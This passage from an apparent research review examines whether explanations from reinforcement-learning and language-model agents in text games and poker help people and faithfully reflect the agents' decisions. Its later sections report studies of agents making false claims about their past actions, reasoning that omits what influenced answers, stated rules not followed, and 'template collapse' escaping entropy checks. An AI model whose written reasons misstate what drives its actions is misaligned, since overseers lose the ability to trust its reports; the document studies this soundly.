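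Part of this gain may come from participants repeating the researchers' wording. The researchers had introduced the reward bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, and one of the four basic ideas that earned participants credit was that the agent tries to maximize its score. Of the 46 people who mentioned this idea, 36 had seen the bars.

### When the comparison group gets a worse explanation

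*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) reports a clearer gain in prediction, but from a weaker comparison. Its counterfactual explanations show a situation in which the agent would have acted differently. The method looks for a situation that the agent could reach in a few steps, by moves it is likely to make, and in which it would reliably choose the other action.

In RACCER's user study, an agent moved around a 5-by-5 grid and tried to shoot a dragon, with trees and walls in the way. For each of two agents, participants studied 10 situations with explanations and then predicted the agent's action in 10 new ones without explanations. The 63 people who had seen RACCER's counterfactuals predicted 76.19% of actions correctly. The 58 who had seen counterfactuals from an older method, GANterfactual-RL, predicted 70.94% correctly (*p* = 0.0185), or about one fewer correct answer in 20.

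Every group received explanations, so RACCER may have helped people or the older method may have misled them. The second possibility is serious because, when Gajcin and Dusparic tested the older method's counterfactuals for this game, the agent chose the predicted action in only 58% of them, compared with 100% for RACCER. If the study included similar examples, some people in the comparison group learned from false explanations.

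The two agents also had different priorities. One walked around walls to keep costs down, and the other chopped through them to save time. At the end, participants had to say which agent they would use for each goal. They were right 53% of the time with RACCER and 59% with the older method. The difference is not significant, and both scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing. People who could predict about three quarters of the agents' moves had therefore learned little about what the agents were trying to do.

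The explanations in the 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues were sentences about single moves, which makes them the most like HEX-RL's among these prediction experiments. Each of the 29 participants predicted the next move in the search-and-rescue game, read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct answer were about four times as high with explanations based on a decision-tree path as with none. But the "no explanation" figure comes from the same people's first guesses, so some of the improvement could come from having a second try. A control group that guessed twice without an explanation would show how much.

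### Right predictions from a wrong mental model

People can also predict a system well without any explanation. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,250 people on 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Each person looked at a feed ranked by one algorithm, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

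Popowski and colleagues expected people to predict an algorithm's output successfully only if its underlying idea was available (it comes readily to mind), compact (it forms a single concept) and aligned (the person and the algorithm apply it in the same way). Average accuracy was 85% for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% for the rest; guessing would give 50%. Technical complexity mattered much less. People could predict a neural network that ranked posts by toxicity, but did little better than chance with a simple formula based on the proportion of commas.

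Participants also described how they thought the algorithm worked. Those whose description matched it completely predicted 97.5% of rankings correctly, and those who were completely wrong averaged 55%. But 8% of all participants scored at least 80% with a description that matched weakly or not at all. One woman put posts with fewer words at the top. The algorithm she was predicting used a ratio of likes, retweets and views, but she was right 87% of the time because her rule usually gave the same order for the posts she saw.

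Suppose one person thinks a text-game agent collects treasure, and another thinks it takes anything it can carry. Both will predict "take egg" in *Zork I*. To find out who is right, researchers would have to ask them what the agent will do with something worthless, such as the leaflet in the mailbox. A fair prediction test therefore needs situations where the likely misunderstandings lead to different answers.

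### Following a plan

To follow an agent's plan, a person needs to know which steps matter and in what order. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) tested whether people could learn this about teams of robots in a grid world. Each robot had its own policy and saw only its immediate surroundings, so the order of some tasks varied or was unclear.

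In one study, 20 people answered questions about robots' plans, such as whether one task always had to come before another. They averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with new summaries that combined the robots' plans, and 3.1 with separate charts for each robot. In another study, 21 people read template explanations that answered "when", "why not" and "what" questions. For example, one explanation was that task A must be complete before two robots can do task C, and that task B may need to be complete too. Participants answered significantly more questions correctly with these explanations than with ones adapted from a method for single agents.

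Neither study had a group without explanations, and participants could consult the summary or explanation as they answered. The results partly show that people find an answer more easily when the text contains it. The older explanations left out uncertain conditions, which put their readers at a disadvantage.

The distinction between "must" and "may" would still be useful in text games, but HEX-RL's sequence explanations can't express it. An explanation that used "may" could show a player that going round the north side of the house is only one way to reach the window.

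*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* comes closest to testing whether explanations help people carry out a plan as well as understand it. In its collaborative StarCraft II task, naming the action that the agent's current action would enable helped people choose their own next move.

### Letting people play from HEX-RL's explanations

In the HEX-RL study, raters said how confident they were that they could match the agent's score by following its explanation. Peng and colleagues don't report having people play to check these ratings, and none of the other experiments covered here ran such a test in a text game.

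Jericho would make such an experiment fairly easy, since it can start every player from the same saved position. The participants should be new to the game and shouldn't see the agent's transcript beforehand. Each would get the goal, and the groups would differ in what else they received:

- nothing more;
- the agent's full list of commands;
- HEX-RL's sequence explanation;
- a random selection of the agent's steps, as long as HEX-RL's explanation.

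The researchers would record each player's score, whether they reached the goal and how many commands they used. People with the full list could probably match the agent without understanding anything, so their results would show how well a player can do by copying alone. Players who read HEX-RL's explanations should do better than those given only the goal if the explanations are useful, and better than those given a random selection of steps if HEX-RL also chooses the right ones.

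The *Library* explanation would be a good test because it omits unlocking the door. A player with only the explanation would type "undo door", find the door locked and have to work out the missing step.

Afterwards, everybody could play again from a different starting point without their notes. In *Zork I*, for example, "up, take egg" works from the forest path but not from the front of the house. Players who had learned where the egg is, not just what to type, should do better in this second game.

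The participants should also answer the confidence question from HEX-RL before they play. If the most confident people do no better than the others, HEX-RL's original confidence ratings are poor evidence that anyone could follow the explanations.

The goal would have to be difficult enough that many newcomers fail without help. HEX-RL scores so low in *Zork I* that some people might match it without an explanation. If half of the players given only the goal succeeded, and three quarters of those also given the explanation did, the experiment would need about 58 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Four groups would need about 230 people in total, fewer than the *xSRL* study recruited.

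### Finding faults

The best evidence that explanations help people find faults comes from *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained agents to make coffee from odd ingredients, such as lava, in a modified *Crafter*. They then changed something in the world so that the agent failed or took a roundabout route, and asked 70 people to identify the change.

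All participants watched a video of the run and saw four snapshots from it. Beside each snapshot, the 37 people in the explanation group also saw a picture of what the agent had expected the world to look like. The researchers produced these pictures with a "reverse world model", which estimates the earlier state from an action and the state that followed, whereas an ordinary world model predicts the next state from the present state and an action. Given the action that the agent should have taken, the reverse model generates a picture of the situation in which the agent would have taken that action.

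Participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random answer had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Change to the world | With explanations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| Moving an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Obstructing an essential object | 62% | 27% |
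| Removing an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The effect is large, and it is significant for every change. The control group received no explanations, and people who did receive them took no longer. But the researchers deliberately trained each agent on a single map that never changed, so the picture of what the agent expected was probably close to a picture of the original map. A control group given a plain picture of that map might have spotted the changes just as well. If so, the explanations helped people find what had changed without teaching them much about the policy.

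The participants found faults but didn't correct them. Singh and colleagues suggest that people could use such explanations to control an agent by changing its surroundings but leave this for later work.

The agent in Anderson and colleagues' study had a fault. During training, it had sometimes attacked friendly units at random, and it still predicted penalties when it attacked enemies. Eight participants noticed this fault, which the researchers call "paranoia", and all eight had seen the reward bars. About half of all participants saw the bars, so if the bars made no difference, the chance that all eight had seen them would be about 1 in 256. The researchers picked out this pattern after examining many others, so it is weaker evidence than that figure suggests. Most people who saw the bars missed the fault, though nobody had asked them to look for one.

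Researchers could run a similar test with HEX-RL. They would put a false fact, such as (player, has, bottle), into its knowledge graph, save the resulting game and ask people what went wrong. The control group would see only the transcript, and the others would also see explanations such as "I have bottle". To test correction, participants could edit the graph and researchers could rerun the agent. Popowski and colleagues note that detecting errors often requires knowledge of a system's internals, so people who are good at predicting an agent may not be good at detecting its errors.

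### Trust without better performance

Explanations can do harm if they make people trust an agent more than its performance justifies. In Singh and colleagues' study, people who were given explanations reported significantly more trust, although they had just watched the agents run into trouble four times. At least one of the questions asked about "the tool", which could mean the agent or the explanations. Trusting the explanations may be reasonable, since they had helped. But if people meant the agent, the explanations had raised their trust in a system they had only seen perform badly.

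Trust and performance don't always rise together. Madumal and colleagues' causal explanations improved people's predictions but did not significantly increase their trust. The more detailed reasons in Ehsan and colleagues' *Frogger* study raised confidence, but the study did not test whether participants' understanding had improved. None of these studies clearly shows trust rising while measured performance stayed the same.

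Zhang and colleagues' results cover how well people predicted the agent and how helpful they found the explanations, but not how far they trusted the agent. The odds of a correct prediction were about 14 times as high with the path explanations as with explanations written from sample moves, but only about four times as high as with no explanation. This suggests that the explanations based on sample moves made people's predictions worse, though Zhang and colleagues don't report a direct test of that. Yet when participants compared the two kinds for helpfulness, they showed no significant preference. They preferred a human expert's explanations to the path ones, but didn't predict significantly better with them.

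## Do the reasons that language-model agents write explain their actions?

A language model generates each word from all the text before it, including its own output, so a reason that an agent writes before a command can influence that command but doesn't have to. Most of the evidence on whether it does is indirect.

### Thinking as a move in the game

The best-known format for writing these reasons is ReAct ("reasoning and acting"), which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. ReAct adds a "think" action to the agent's ordinary commands. The game replies "OK" to a thought, and nothing in the game changes.

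*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) gives an example from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, in which the task is to put a spray bottle on the toilet. The first thought is a plan to find the bottle, take it and put it on the toilet. The second is a list of likely places to look, such as the cabinets and the sink, and a decision to start with cabinet 1. The command "go to cabinet 1" follows, and the game lists a cloth, a bar of soap and a soap bottle there. When the spray bottle turns up in another cabinet, the next thought is that the agent now needs to take it.

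These thoughts include both kinds of explanation that HEX-RL produces separately. The plan is a temporally extended explanation, because it connects taking the bottle with the toilet. The thought about finding the bottle is closer to an immediate explanation.

This example is part of the prompt. A standard ReAct prompt for ALFWorld contains two worked examples followed by a new task, and the model continues in the same style. Some of what looks like an agent's way of reasoning may therefore be copied from the examples.

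### How well do these agents play?

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 25 Infocom games, including *Zork I*. At each turn, the model received the full game history, including its own earlier reasoning, and then wrote a brief reason and a single command. It could play for up to 500 steps and return to any earlier position.

The researchers measured progress by how many of the necessary puzzles and milestones a model completed, because the games' own points are a poor measure of progress. Each model played once with only the material that came in the game's box, and once with the official hint booklet as well. The hints are often cryptic and don't provide a full walkthrough.

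| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Games finished with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2% | 23.8% | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.8% | 7.7% | 0 |

No model finished a game without hints. Extending GPT-5's games to 800 steps raised its progress only to 41.2% without hints and 74.7% with them. These scores are from August 2025, and newer models probably play better. The scores also can't be compared directly with HEX-RL's, which are in points and mostly come from other games.

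Some of the failures matter for explanation. As the history grew, sometimes past 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), models often made false claims about what they had already done, such as saying they had picked up an item when they hadn't. In *Zork I*, models claimed to have dropped a matchbook in the Studio when they had dropped it in the Atlantis Room. In *Wishbringer*, most models failed to climb back down a cliff, though they only had to reverse the directions they had followed on the way up.

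Like HEX-RL's "I have bottle", a reason based on such a mistake can be wrong about the game and still explain why the agent acted. If a model goes to the Studio and writes that it left the matchbook there when it didn't, the false memory may well be why it went.

### Changing the thoughts

Verma and colleagues tested what makes ReAct work by rewriting the examples in its prompt. They ran four models on ALFWorld's six types of task, such as putting an object somewhere, heating it or cleaning it. The two GPT-3.5 models played 134 games with each prompt, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played 60. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed.

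| Change to the examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard ReAct) | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| Thoughts in reverse order | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30 | 50 |
| Thoughts with no useful content | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Failed commands in place of advice | 43.3 | 47 | 50 | 53.3 |
| Failed commands, with reasons for the failure | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30 |

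All three OpenAI models did much better when the examples had all their thoughts at the start, even though the original claim for ReAct was that alternating thoughts with actions helps. Claude 3 Opus did slightly worse, by four games out of 60.

The thoughts with no useful content were stock phrases, such as advice to take a deep breath and work step by step. If the models relied on the content of the thoughts, this change should have made them play much worse. It made little difference to the two GPT-3.5 models. GPT-4 completed 22 tasks instead of 14, but with only 60 games, the difference could easily be due to chance.

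Verma and colleagues conclude that the content of the thoughts hardly matters, but the results for Claude 3 Opus, the best player with the standard prompt, don't fit that conclusion. It completed 34 tasks with the normal thoughts and only 18 with the empty ones, a drop too large to attribute to chance. It did just as badly when the examples explained failed commands instead of giving advice. The strongest model may therefore have been using the content of its thoughts when the weaker ones weren't, though one model is weak evidence for a general rule.

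### Changing the examples

The choice of examples had a larger and more consistent effect. In standard ReAct, both examples show the same type of task as the new task. The researchers replaced one or both with examples of another type.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the same type of task | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
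| One from another type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
| Both from another type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |
| Same type, with synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50 |

Every model almost always failed when given no example of the right type. Verma and colleagues take this as evidence that the models were imitating the examples rather than reasoning about the task. Some models were also sensitive to vocabulary. Changing words such as "cabinet" to "cupboard" in the examples, but not in the game, cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate to 1.6%, while GPT-3.5 Instruct and Claude 3 Opus still performed well.

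Missing commands may explain part of the collapse, but they can't explain all of it. An example of putting an object somewhere doesn't include the command for heating one, so a model might reason correctly and still not know what to type. But in a further test, GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when the examples involved putting away one object and the new task involved putting away two, which takes the same commands.

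### What success rates show about reasons

These experiments measured how often the models succeeded, not whether their thoughts explained their commands. A model that does equally well with empty thoughts doesn't need useful ones to reach that score, but it may still use them when it has them. Similarly, an agent that reads words and an agent that sees only codes can reach the same score in different ways.

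The researchers report one measure of what the models did after writing a thought, which is how often the next command was invalid. The rate was 40% for GPT-3.5 Instruct and 80% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These models were clearly bad at turning thoughts into workable commands, but an invalid command can still follow logically from a thought. If a model wrongly writes that it is holding the spray bottle and then tries to put it down, the thought explains the error well.

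A more direct method is to keep the game the same and change the model's written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 for models answering questions, by cutting the reasoning short, rewording it or adding mistakes. In the same year, Turpin and colleagues biased a model's answers by adding features to its prompts, and found that the model's reasoning didn't mention those features. This is good evidence that written reasoning can omit what influenced an answer, but neither experiment involved an agent playing a long game.

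### Newer models

*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), a peer-reviewed version of the ReAct study, adds GPT-4o, Llama 3.1-8B and WebShop, a simulated online shop. It also concludes that success depends mainly on how similar the examples are to the task. Both added models are from 2024, so this extends the result only slightly.

The strongest recent models may not depend on copying similar tasks from their prompts. The *TextQuests* prompt gives instructions but no worked examples, yet GPT-5 completes more than a third of a game's milestones. It could be drawing on training data about the games, which are decades old and well known. But access to hint booklets nearly doubled its progress, which suggests that it hadn't simply memorized the solutions.

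Phan and colleagues also report that models that wrote more reasoning at each step generally made more progress, up to a point. This could mean that reasoning helps, or that better models write more. Running the empty-thought test on current models would help separate these explanations.

Many newer models reason at length in a separate text before they write the answer that the user sees. In *TextQuests*, that answer includes a brief reason. The model may already have chosen a command in the long text. The brief reason would then summarize or justify that decision, even though it appears before the command.

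### Reasoning that would fit any room

Researchers can train language-model agents further with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for success in a game. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) found in *RAGEN-2* that this can cause what they call template collapse, in which the agent's reasoning stays fluent and varied but no longer depends on the situation. In a text game, an agent might write "I should explore carefully before I commit to anything" in the kitchen and something equally general in the cellar.

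Researchers often watch for trouble in training by measuring entropy, which is high when a model's output is varied and zero when it is always the same. Template collapse can escape this measure, as a standard identity from information theory shows:

*H*(*Z*) = *I*(*X*; *Z*) + *H*(*Z* | *X*)

*X* is the model's full input before it reasons, and *Z* is the reasoning it writes. *H*(*Z*) is how varied the reasoning is across all inputs, and *H*(*Z* | *X*) is how varied it remains when the input is fixed. The mutual information, *I*(*X*; *Z*), is how much the reasoning reveals about the input. The usual measures track *H*(*Z* | *X*), which can stay high while *I*(*X*; *Z*) falls to zero.

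The table compares four invented agents that each visit four rooms equally often: a kitchen, a living room, a cellar and a forest path. Each agent picks at random from the thoughts available to it. Entropy is in bits, where one bit is the variety of a fair coin toss.

| What the agent writes | *H*(*Z*) | *H*(*Z* given *X*) | *I*(*X*; *Z*) | Thoughts matched to the right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
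| One of two thoughts specific to the room | 3 | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| One thought specific to the room | 2 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| One of the same eight thoughts in every room | 3 | 3 | 0 | 25% |
| The same thought in every room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |

The third agent has undergone template collapse, because its thoughts contain no information about where it is. Yet somebody who looked only at how much the thoughts vary within each room would rate it the best of the four.

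The last column is a small version of a test that Wang and colleagues use. They take a thought and a batch of situations, one of which produced it, and compute how likely the model would be to write that thought in each situation. The thought counts as matched if the probability is highest for the situation that produced it. Guessing is right 25% of the time with four rooms and 1.56% of the time (1/64) with 64 situations. With 64 situations, a score near 1.56% therefore indicates that the reasoning no longer depends on the situation.

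The researchers trained models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on tasks such as box-pushing puzzles, mathematics and web shopping. Scores on the matching test fell before success rates did, while entropy stayed high. Across training runs, the best measure of dependence on the situation had only a moderate rank correlation with success, at 0.39. The correlations for entropy were weak and in the wrong direction, between −0.11 and −0.14.

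### Why training can cause this

In this kind of training, the model attempts the same problem several times and learns from the differences in reward. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, there is little to learn. But training usually also aims to keep the model close to its original version and to keep its output varied. These aims apply equally to every problem, whatever the rewards. When the rewards barely differ, these aims have the most influence, and they favor reasoning that is varied but general.

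To test this account, Wang and colleagues sorted problems by how much the rewards varied between attempts, divided them into quarters, and trained a separate model on each. Both success and dependence on the situation fell steadily from the quarter with the most variation to the one with the least. As a remedy, they train mainly on problems where the rewards differ. For a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised the best success rate on the box-pushing puzzle from 12.9% to 28.9%, and the average over four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%.

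The tasks didn't include adventure games, but template collapse seems likely in any game where an agent keeps getting stuck at the same score, as HEX-RL did at 1 point out of 300 in *Deephome*. When every attempt earns the same reward, training does little to make a language model write differently about different rooms.

### Passing the test without being accurate

If an agent acts for different reasons in different rooms, thoughts that would fit any room can't accurately explain its actions. So if its reasoning has collapsed into templates, its explanations are poor regardless of their other qualities.

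A good score on the matching test doesn't make a model's stated reasons accurate, however. HEX-RL's "I am in the Rare Books now" would be easy to match to the right room, but it doesn't explain why the agent went west. A language model could begin every thought with the room's name and an accurate list of its contents, then choose its command without using the thought. The test wouldn't detect this, because it only measures whether the thought depends on the situation.

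### Explanations in poker

Two 2026 studies examined language models playing Texas Hold'em poker. Poker is useful here because a program can calculate two numbers that bear on most decisions. Equity is the player's chance of winning the hand. Pot odds are the chips a player must add to stay in, divided by the pot after adding them. If staying in costs 10 chips and the pot would then hold 60, the pot odds are about 0.17, and a player with higher equity than that should usually stay in.

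In the first study, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TriEx*, had six language models play against each other and against simple programs. Each model wrote a short explanation before it acted. A language-model judge and a fixed set of rules then compared the explanation with the action, the equity and the pot odds. They labelled it "rationalized" if it contradicted these, gave an implausible justification or left out something important. (Ehsan and colleagues use "rationalization" in a broader sense.)

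| Stage of the hand | Decisions | Rationalized, according to the judge | Rationalized, according to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any shared cards | 1,533 | 31% | 15% |
| After three shared cards | 411 | 61% | 27% |
| After four | 291 | 64% | 33% |
| After five | 192 | 65% | 39% |

The share of rationalized explanations roughly doubled after the first stage. The researchers attribute this to the greater complexity of later stages, when players have more cards and a longer betting history to consider.

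Some of the increase may come from how rationalization was measured. The rules labelled all 278 high-risk actions as rationalized, which suggests that risk was partly built into the definition. These actions were also more common late in a hand. Without them, the rate under the rules still rises from about 7% at the first stage to about 27% at the last. The researchers also found that the language-model judges became less reliable after the first stage, so the judges' figures for later stages deserve some caution.

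A larger problem is that neither check examines the model's internal workings. If a model ignores the odds, stays in on a hunch that its opponent is bluffing, and writes exactly that, its explanation could count as rationalized even though it is accurate. Another model might pay to stay in out of habit but cite the correct odds, and its explanation would count as faithful. The study shows that explanations fit the cards less well later in a hand, which doesn't necessarily mean that they describe the model less accurately.

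A separate experiment in *TriEx* comes closer to testing what influences a decision. Each model kept a written profile of its opponents, with numbers for traits such as aggressiveness. The researchers changed one number, left everything else alone and reran the decision 50 times for each model and direction of change. The action changed about a quarter of the time, and the shifts were in the expected direction in nearly 90% of cases. The written beliefs therefore affected play, which gives some support to explanations such as "I folded because this opponent rarely bluffs", although the experiment tested the profiles and not the explanations.

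### From reasoning to decision to action

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) separates two ways an agent's written reasoning can fail to explain its actions. The agent may act against its stated decision, or that decision may not follow from its reasoning.

The first failure was rare. Wang asked models to write their decision on a separate line, then compared that line with the action they took. The two differed in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A cruder program that searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" found mismatches in 26% of cases for Claude and 22% for Gemini, but most of these were the program's errors. For example, a model might mention calling (paying to stay in) before it settles on raising, and the program could record calling as the decision.

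The low figures are weaker evidence about reasons than they seem, because a model that has just written "raise" only has to repeat it to pass. It could have chosen to raise for any reason, or for none.

For the second failure, Wang had models write out their equity, the pot odds, a rule and a decision. The rule was to fold if the equity was below the pot odds, to raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise to call. In one case, Claude put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, and restated the rule correctly. The rule required a raise because the equity was more than 0.05 above the pot odds, but Claude decided to call, saying its hand was too marginal to raise.

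Claude misapplied rules in this way in 11.3% of its usable decisions, and DeepSeek did so in 3.1%. These are minimum figures, because Wang counted a misapplication only when the decision also differed from the recommended one. DeepSeek's figure is also less certain, because only 62% of its responses included the lines needed for the check.

This is fairly strong evidence that the stated rule didn't determine those decisions, and it doesn't require access to the network. Nearly all of Claude's misapplications (99.5%) were too cautious. If Claude couldn't compare two numbers, it would presumably have erred in both directions. When Wang told Claude to apply the rule mechanically and ignore doubts about the hand, misapplications fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions.

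Claude's remark about its marginal hand may therefore have been the more accurate part of its explanation. Knowing that Claude plays cautiously with such hands would help a reader predict its next decision more than knowing the rule would. But even when a decision matches the rule, that doesn't prove the rule produced it, because caution and the rule often lead to the same decision.

### Applying this to adventure games

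The check on stated decisions is easy to apply to text-based games. An agent can write its intended command on a separate line, and a program can compare that line with the command the agent enters. Judging by the poker results, mismatches will probably be rare, and researchers who look for them in free text will probably overcount them.

Checking whether a decision follows from the reasoning is harder. Adventure games have no equivalent of pot odds, and most thoughts don't contain a numerical rule. Some contradictions would still be obvious. If an agent writes that it needs a light before entering the cellar and that it has none, then goes down anyway, its stated reasoning didn't determine its move. Researchers could also use Jericho's record of where each object is to find false claims, such as an agent saying it has the lamp when the lamp is still on the trophy case.

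The poker results also suggest checking explanations from late in a game separately from early ones. A hand of poker has four betting stages, while a game in *TextQuests* can last 500 steps. Models in *TextQuests* made more false claims about the past as the history grew. The reasons they give for their actions may also become less accurate, but nobody seems to have measured this.

In *TextQuests*, the agent's earlier reasoning stays in its input, so a researcher could edit a written reason and see whether the agent's later actions change. Suppose an agent in the living room of *Zork I* writes "The cellar may be dark, so I'll take the lamp." The researcher could change this to "The lamp looks valuable, so I'll take it" and let the agent play on. The next command would probably be the same, but the agent might behave differently in the cellar. If it lights the lamp just as readily after the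 change, the written reason probably had little effect on what it did later. This result would not show why the agent took the lamp, since a language model can learn that cellars are dark without writing it down.
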